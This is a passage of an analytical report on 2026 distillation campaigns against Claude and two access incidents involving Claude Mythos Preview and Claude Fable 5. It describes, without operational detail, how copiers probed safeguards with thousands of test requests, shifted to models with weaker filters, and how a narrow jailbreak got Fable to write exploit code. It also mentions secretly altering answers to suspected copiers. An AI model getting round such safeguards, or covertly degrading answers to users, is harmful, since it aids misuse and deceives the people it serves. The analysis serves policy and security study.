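Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert doubts this, and thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic then attributed to DeepSeek would have at most a negligible effect on a new model. He took the larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously, estimating that they yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training.

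A developer who has collected many answers from a teacher model still has most of the work to do. The student has to start from a strong base model, and the developer has to fit the new data into an existing training process, where a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse. Reinforcement learning then takes a lot of computing, mostly to generate the student's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Lambert argues that distillation matters less now that this stage has grown. Writing later in 2026 as natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

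*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also says outputs from leading models are an excellent way to start off a student model's reasoning, but are "far from being the primary driver of progress" at Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would most hurt independent developers that lack a large technology company's data.

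Part of this argument is out of date, because Lambert's estimate used the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed by February, and the company's September report describes far larger ones. Copiers also use a teacher model for more than answers. The teacher can write practice tasks, clean data and grade attempts, which would help with the reinforcement learning that sceptics consider decisive. Lambert replies that grading by models is unreliable and that Fable 5 would be too expensive to use for it.

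Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, want sanctions against the companies involved, but concede that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". They worry that the gains could compound, because a developer that copies good coding ability can use it to build its next model faster. Comparing a student model's test scores before and after distillation would not capture that benefit.

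The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues partly support both sides. Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, as the sceptics would expect. But students trained with both did better than those trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the teacher's outputs added something that reinforcement learning did not. Whether that holds for a leading model depends on how good its developer's own data is and whether an open model could have served as the teacher. A Chinese developer could find out by training the same base model with and without Claude's outputs, though it would have little reason to publish the result.

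## Developers' reports of copying and account fraud

Experiments can show how much a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, but not who is collecting outputs from commercial services or how many they have collected. The companies that run those services can see some of this in their records, and in 2026 they published some of their findings.

### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these developers had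 no granted access.

MiniMax and Moonshot mainly collected examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek focused more on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers. It also asked Claude for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to steer users away from censored topics.

Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. The metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax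 moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had got round OpenAI's access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Google's figure covers a single attack, so although it is far below Anthropic's total, it doesn't show that Gemini attracted less copying than Claude.

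### Seven developers by September

In September 2026, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It gave counts for five of them, from which one can work out rough daily averages:

| Developer | Period | Exchanges attributed to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
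| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who was copying fastest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. At that rate, DeepSeek would have generated the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February in about four hours. However, Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's two busiest weeks. Its February post also doesn't say what period the earlier figure covers, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the two figures.

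Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. In a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic reported over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic had previously published a smaller figure for the campaign.

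The periods for the two figures overlap by about five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic used the same method both times, Alibaba's total from April 22 to July 31 was between 151 million and 180 million exchanges. At least 122 million of these came after June 5, an average of about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. The daily rate would then have more than tripled after Anthropic discovered the campaign. However, Anthropic may have later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba, in which case the growth was smaller.

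Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. That would be a lot for someone typing into a chat window but less unusual for a coding agent, which may send dozens of requests to finish one task.

### Customers who used Claude without knowing it

Some of the exchanges began with people who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who reached its models through other companies' coding tools.

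Xiaomi's customers got their answers from Xiaomi's own model, MiMo. The company then ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of a new model partly to attract conversations for this purpose, since most of the copying began as the trial was ending.

Real requests are valuable for training because they cover the tasks that customers care about, and they are hard for a filter to recognise as copying because most of them are what they appear to be. Customers had entrusted confidential information to these services. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user's requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers probably didn't know that their data was going to an American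 company, and Anthropic thinks sending it there likely broke privacy laws and the developers' own terms.

### The resale market

Chinese developers generally reach Claude through businesses that also serve many other people. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes this market, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk. It has several kinds of participants:

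- Account suppliers register or acquire accounts in bulk. Specialists provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and false identity documents, and agents even travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will complete an identity check in person.
- Proxy resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", send customers' requests to the model through these accounts. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on.
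- Users include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies.
- Log buyers pay for records of other people's exchanges with the model and use them for training.

Resold access can cost 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers keep their costs down by using free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several customers and selling logs. Some cheat by charging for a leading model and passing the requests to a cheaper one. Some people in China pay less for access than legitimate customers elsewhere, although geographic restrictions should make it more expensive for them.

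The low prices also attract ordinary users, such as students who want help with homework. Their exchanges generate logs, and developers who buy those logs help pay for the users' discount. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save exchanges without their customers' knowledge.

SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors for its training, so it did not need an account with Anthropic or a proxy reseller. Account checks can't stop such a buyer directly, but they can reduce the supply of transcripts. The buyer also risks getting a weaker model's answers if the transcripts come from a dishonest reseller.

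According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges with these models. That is plausible given the company's earlier campaign, but the market is profitable enough that MiniMax could also have entered it for the money.

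### Stolen keys

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to a service. Anyone who has the key can send requests as that customer, and the service bills the customer for them.

Proxy resellers use stolen keys as well as fraudulent accounts, and other criminals use stolen keys too. Anthropic describes several break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment to keep it private. They stole one target's AI keys from its software suppliers, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, whose systems they broke into.

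Checking the customer's identity would not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a legitimate company. Either the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used, or the owner has to notice the charges. This stolen key worked long enough to be useful in several attacks, but one case can't show how long stolen keys usually last.

### Why one ban changes little

Operators of proxy networks expect to lose accounts. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" and found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If a network of 20,000 accounts spreads its traffic evenly, banning one account removes 0.005% of its capacity until the account is replaced, which can take only hours.

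A ban costs the attacker the price of a new account. In the period covered by Anthropic's June letter, Alibaba got an average of about 1,150 exchanges from each account. If a new account cost $10, a figure chosen only for illustration, replacing every account would add less than one cent to the cost of each exchange. If Anthropic banned accounts twice as fast, the added cost would still be less than two cents. Bans can therefore become a serious obstacle only if they come very early in an account's life or if new accounts are expensive.

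Banning many accounts together doesn't necessarily work either. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Smaller operations also recover from bans. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, some with links to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic also worked with partners to shut down the platform's relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partner companies, under terms that let them avoid having their data stored and also limited what Anthropic could see.

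### Linking accounts, checking identities and hiding reasoning

Anthropic responds by trying to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts, so that it can act against all of them together. A single request often shows no sign of copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. It looks like copying only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Linking accounts exposes patterns that filters miss when they judge one item at a time, but proxy networks make accounts harder to link by mixing copying with unrelated customers' requests.

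Users who show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity, and Anthropic bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters often exploited. These checks make accounts harder to get, but a recruited person with genuine documents can pass them.

Anthropic's other main defence is to summarise Claude's reasoning. Developers have tried hard to get the full reasoning. One sent more than 12,000 test requests to see which would get past Anthropic's defences. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that stops nearly every attempt may fail soon afterwards if the attacker can test it easily and reuse whatever works.

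The best evidence that a safeguard changed a copier's behaviour is the case of Zhipu. Before releasing its model GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to get cybersecurity training data from Claude Fable 5. Fable's cyber safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the security problems, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

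Anthropic does not explain how it knows the employees' reasons. If it is right, Zhipu could get accounts that reached Fable, but content filters made those accounts much less useful. In that case, Fable's strong safeguards moved the copying to another company's leading model and may have reduced the quality of the copying.

A researcher in an unsupported region used Claude for work on bird flu. Anthropic's biological filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which is from its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that their help was mostly clerical. The life-science platform also adapted to the filters, by using other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

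### How far to trust the counts

Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns to particular developers "with high confidence", but the account records and traffic data others would need to check this are private. For instance, it has not named MiniMax's shell company, so outsiders can't search company registers for a connection between the two. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports action against the Chinese developers, acknowledges that the debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies.

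The resale market makes it harder to attribute requests to a developer. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying who sent one request from an account does not establish who sent the next. Anthropic may have enough information to tell the developers' requests apart, but an error could attribute millions of exchanges to the wrong developer.

It is also unclear how many of the exchanges went into training. Some may have come from Chinese programmers, who are among the resellers' ordinary customers. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure as well as to collect outputs. Most of the over 3 million exchanges Zhipu sent in ten days were for cleaning up outputs it had already collected. A request to tidy a transcript or grade an answer may help the developer, but it doesn't produce a new example of Claude solving a problem.

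Exchanges also vary greatly in length. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.4 and 3.7 trillion tokens if they were as long as those in Lambert's estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot, but the total could be a small fraction of that if most were short grading tasks.

Undetected copying would make the true totals higher than those reported. Better detection could also make copying appear to grow when it hadn't. Anthropic reported over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax in February but published no count for it in September. MiniMax may have copied less, or its proxy service may now mix its collection with paying customers' requests so thoroughly that Anthropic can't count it.

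Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these campaigns. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, connects the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's prospects as a public company, since investors want to know whether competitors can cheaply copy its lead. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. It sent its June letter to senators shortly before a hearing on AI.

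These interests give Anthropic a reason to emphasise the largest numbers, but the disclosures are also embarrassing because they show that companies it had barred used its models for months and that some of its defences failed. OpenAI and Google independently reported similar activity. Chinese developers therefore very likely had extensive effective access to Claude despite having no granted access. The totals for each developer are less certain, and the share that went into training is unknown.

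### Replies and criticism

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusations in June. It did not immediately respond in September either, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), carried by Internazionale.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a more detailed response from Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called the accusations a tactic to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was common across the industry. Less than three months later, Anthropic included SenseTime in its list of accused companies.

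Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is. Anthropic objects to false identities, stolen payment details and use in a country where it does not offer its service. These are separate wrongs, but the line between fraud and standard practice isn't always obvious, and Fortune (2026) reported on a debate about it in February. A developer who openly bought access and trained on the answers might break the seller's terms without committing fraud.

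Critics also accuse American companies of hypocrisy, because the companies trained their own models on huge amounts of internet text, often without permission. Just Security treats this as a serious counterargument, even though it argues for sanctions. The accusation is relevant to whether American developers deserve sympathy, but not to whether the copying took place or how well their access controls work.

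### The US government's response

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). The office's director, Michael Kratsios, conceded in the memorandum that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reports. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the office was concerned these models could appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

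The government promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable. Uren mocked the last promise as a commitment to think about measures without taking any. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, called for specific penalties and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said that beliefs about China's AI industry were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

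Congress was working on a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It was introduced on April 15, according to The Next Web, and a House committee advanced it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine who was carrying out such attacks and who was supplying the fraudulent accounts. It would also create a public list of attackers and allow, but not require, the president to block their property. Just Security considers the assessment especially valuable because it would have to examine how much distillation contributes to each developer's models, which the public record does not show.

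Trade policy hindered penalties. The memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Freifeld reports that in June the Commerce Department decided not to put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although a government committee had judged the company a security risk. More than 100 other Chinese companies were also left off the list, according to Uren.

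Existing export controls did not cover distillation itself. The government briefly applied those controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic shut off both models worldwide. Uren thinks such restrictions would probably have stopped Chinese copying of the models, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using them.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). A few days later, Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

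*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. Other AI experts called the accusation of IP theft "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's outputs are not under copyright.

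Xian's argument is good but incomplete, because Fable had also been available for a few days in June before the export restrictions, and a developer can add another model's outputs late in training. Even so, Moonshot had little time to collect and use a large amount of data. Anthropic's September report does not support the accusation either. According to the report, Moonshot copied mostly Opus, and only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt.

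That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless repeated the claim in a joint advisory (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, a much stronger claim than the White House had made in April.

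The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out before both, in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The advisory still adds some support to the general accusation, because intelligence agencies may have evidence that companies lack. However, Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may partly repeat them.

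China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised to retaliate if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The agencies recommend that American developers look for unusual patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Anthropic had already stopped secretly doing this on Fable 5 after researchers objected. A developer that alters answers needs to be very sure whom it is targeting, which is difficult when copiers and ordinary customers share the same proxy accounts.

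Their third recommendation is for AI companies, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare the activity they see, since copiers spread their work over several services. That could have helped the other American company recognise Zhipu when it moved there from Fable. But as of April, companies were sharing little information about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

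## Case reports: Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's figures on fraudulent accounts cover thousands of users together, but news reports and company statements about two incidents in 2026 are detailed enough to compare what Anthropic had allowed with what particular people managed to do. In April, a small group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to selected partners. In June, researchers at Amazon got past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide.

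### Who was supposed to have Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shared the model. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had run it overnight and had working exploits by morning.

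Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

Anthropic relied on restricting access to the model because, Axios reports, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this disruptive. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had developed better safeguards.

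### The access a forum group reached

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had reached Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The forum's members look for information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group got in partly by using that person's credentials.

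The reported route went through a computer system for the outside vendors that help Anthropic develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It did not go through any of the Glasswing partners, so the list of partners left out some of the people through whom an outsider could reach the model.

Bloomberg's account relies on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. There is little public evidence, beyond the source's statements, of what the group did with it over the previous two weeks.

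The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. One member, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), was interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them". SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If that is true, fear of monitoring discouraged misuse, but monitoring that looks for attacks would have been unlikely to flag someone building a website.

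None of the reports says that the group obtained the model's weights, although "leaked" in the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, could suggest that it did. As far as anyone has shown, the group's members could only use the model, so shutting off the vendor's access would have shut off theirs too.

### Anthropic's response and what remains unknown

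Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems. In the statement, the company did not confirm that the group had used Mythos or address the source's claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The company had reasons to want the incident to seem minor. It was suing the Defense Department, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, and The Next Web notes that the company's case rested partly on how rigorous its access controls were.

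Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. It is unknown whether the contractor's employee had permission to use Mythos, how many people used it, when their access ended, or whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but he was citing Bloomberg's report from two days earlier.

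David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Suppose 2,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one would do so would be 86%. A programme can therefore become insecure as it grows, even if nearly everyone in it is careful.

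Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum had breached the model, China must already have done so. That doesn't follow, because the forum had a member with working credentials, which a foreign intelligence service may not have. The case isn't evidence that a state got in, but it makes it more plausible that one could, since states can also recruit contractors.

Other security specialists disagreed about the cause of the breach. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had not required a sophisticated attack and that the controlled release had failed "at its weakest link". Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software put more weight on motive, and thought outsiders had taken Anthropic's publicity for the model as a challenge to get in.

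### How Fable 5 relates to Mythos 5

On June 9, two months after announcing the preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic also gave Glasswing partners an upgrade, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. The company described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger.

In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic considers Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's. The safeguards separate the public from the hacking abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release in April. An attacker who got past all of the cyber safeguards would have roughly the effective access of a Glasswing partner, but one who got past them for only one kind of request would have far less.

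Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without completing a universal jailbreak.

### From launch to withdrawal and back

Within three days of the launch, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic does not explain how the report reached the government.

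On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order used export control powers, which restrict what foreign countries and people may obtain from the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

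According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern, and the government had so far provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and on July 1 Anthropic restored the model worldwide, 19 days after withdrawing it.

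In the meantime, Anthropic had reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. The classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

That percentage covers only one technique. A variation on it might succeed more often, since Timm and colleagues found that rewording other known jailbreaks made them more effective. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more, so outsiders cannot judge how much the added protection inconveniences honest programmers.

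### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

Anthropic says it gave the same software to other models, and many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws described in the report. All eight models it lists could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Under the NTIA's test of marginal risk, the help that Amazon's researchers got from Fable would therefore add almost no risk.

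Anthropic also argues that Fable's classifiers are meant to block more than dangerous requests. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable than for its earlier models, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches nothing dangerous. It considers the Amazon bypass a minor jailbreak of this kind, which gave access only to routine defensive work.

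But if even Haiku could write the exploit, the task was too easy to show how much Fable would add on harder ones. An attacker could try the same method on better-protected software, where Fable's advantage over weaker models should be larger. The other models may also have had an easier job than Fable, because Anthropic already knew which flaws were there. Anthropic does not describe in its post what it told those models.

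A more informative test would run Fable, with the bypass, and Opus 4.8 on unfamiliar software containing flaws of increasing difficulty. If Fable found no more flaws than Opus, the bypass would be as harmless as Anthropic says. Neither of the company's posts reports such a test.

Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On June 12, the day of the order, it described the flaws as few, minor and previously known, and did not mention any exploit code. It disclosed the code on June 30. Anthropic may not yet have established all the facts when it published the first post, but that post gave customers a somewhat milder picture than the later one.

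The government has published much less. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. His statement does not explain what the officials feared or what Fable could do for an attacker that Opus 4.8 could not.

The closest thing to an official technical opinion comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and we know CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic's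 summary.

On the published evidence, the bypass gave Amazon's researchers little or nothing they could not have got from another model. It is still unclear whether a skilled attacker could have got more out of it.

### Whether withdrawal was proportionate

Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Past testing supports this, since companies kept selling systems in which the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious than narrow ones.

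There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating afterwards. Fable had been public for three days, it ran on the same model as the strongest hacking system Anthropic had built, and nobody could yet be sure how far the bypass went. Switching off a hosted model is reversible, and users lost Fable for less than three weeks, whereas an attack on a hospital or a power grid could do lasting damage. On this view, the order was a precaution that later evidence doesn't undermine, because the government did not know on June 12 that the Amazon findings were harmless.

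The order's terms do not fit that reasoning well, however. A jailbreak works the same way for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order applied only to foreigners, and American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had no cyber safeguards to bypass, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from the people using it for defence. The models that could reproduce the Amazon findings stayed on sale throughout.

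If the government wanted to keep the most capable models away from foreign states, that would explain the order better. It would also explain why Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first and only for American organisations. However, Fable then returned to users in other countries once it had a new classifier, which suggests that the government may also have been concerned about the bypass.

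Outside commentary dealt mainly with the legal basis and the process. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reported that a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration on June 18 to ask why it had acted and whether other companies should expect the same. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, took the main lesson to be that the government has no set process for approving leading models.

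These criticisms would apply even if the bypass had been dangerous. A company can't plan for a withdrawal if it doesn't know what kind of jailbreak will trigger it, and researchers may hesitate to report a small flaw if the result could be a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds.

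After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and faster notice of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a channel for researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable, and began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Two different failures

The two cases involved different gaps between granted and effective access. The forum group had no permission to use Mythos Preview, so the April case was unauthorised entry. The Amazon researchers were using a public product, and only what they got it to do was at issue, so the June case was excess use.

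Stricter control of vendors' credentials might have kept the forum group out. Better classifiers would not have, because the group was reportedly building websites. Checking who was logging in would not have prevented the Fable bypass, since any customer could have tried it. The June 12 directive nevertheless responded to a safeguard failure by restricting who could log in.

The smaller gain in access also drew a far larger official response. If Bloomberg's source is right, the forum group could use the full version of a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to sell, yet the only public response was the company's own investigation. After the Amazon researchers got Fable to do work that Haiku could do, every customer lost access to Fable. The number of possible attackers may partly explain the difference. Only someone with the right credentials could repeat what the forum group did,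 while a bypass of Fable might spread to anyone with an account.

The weakness behind the April case also affects the newer models. Anthropic still protects the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who may use it, and it plans to admit more organisations. Each one adds employees and perhaps contractors, so Lindner's argument about numbers becomes stronger as the programme expands.

### How often such incidents happen

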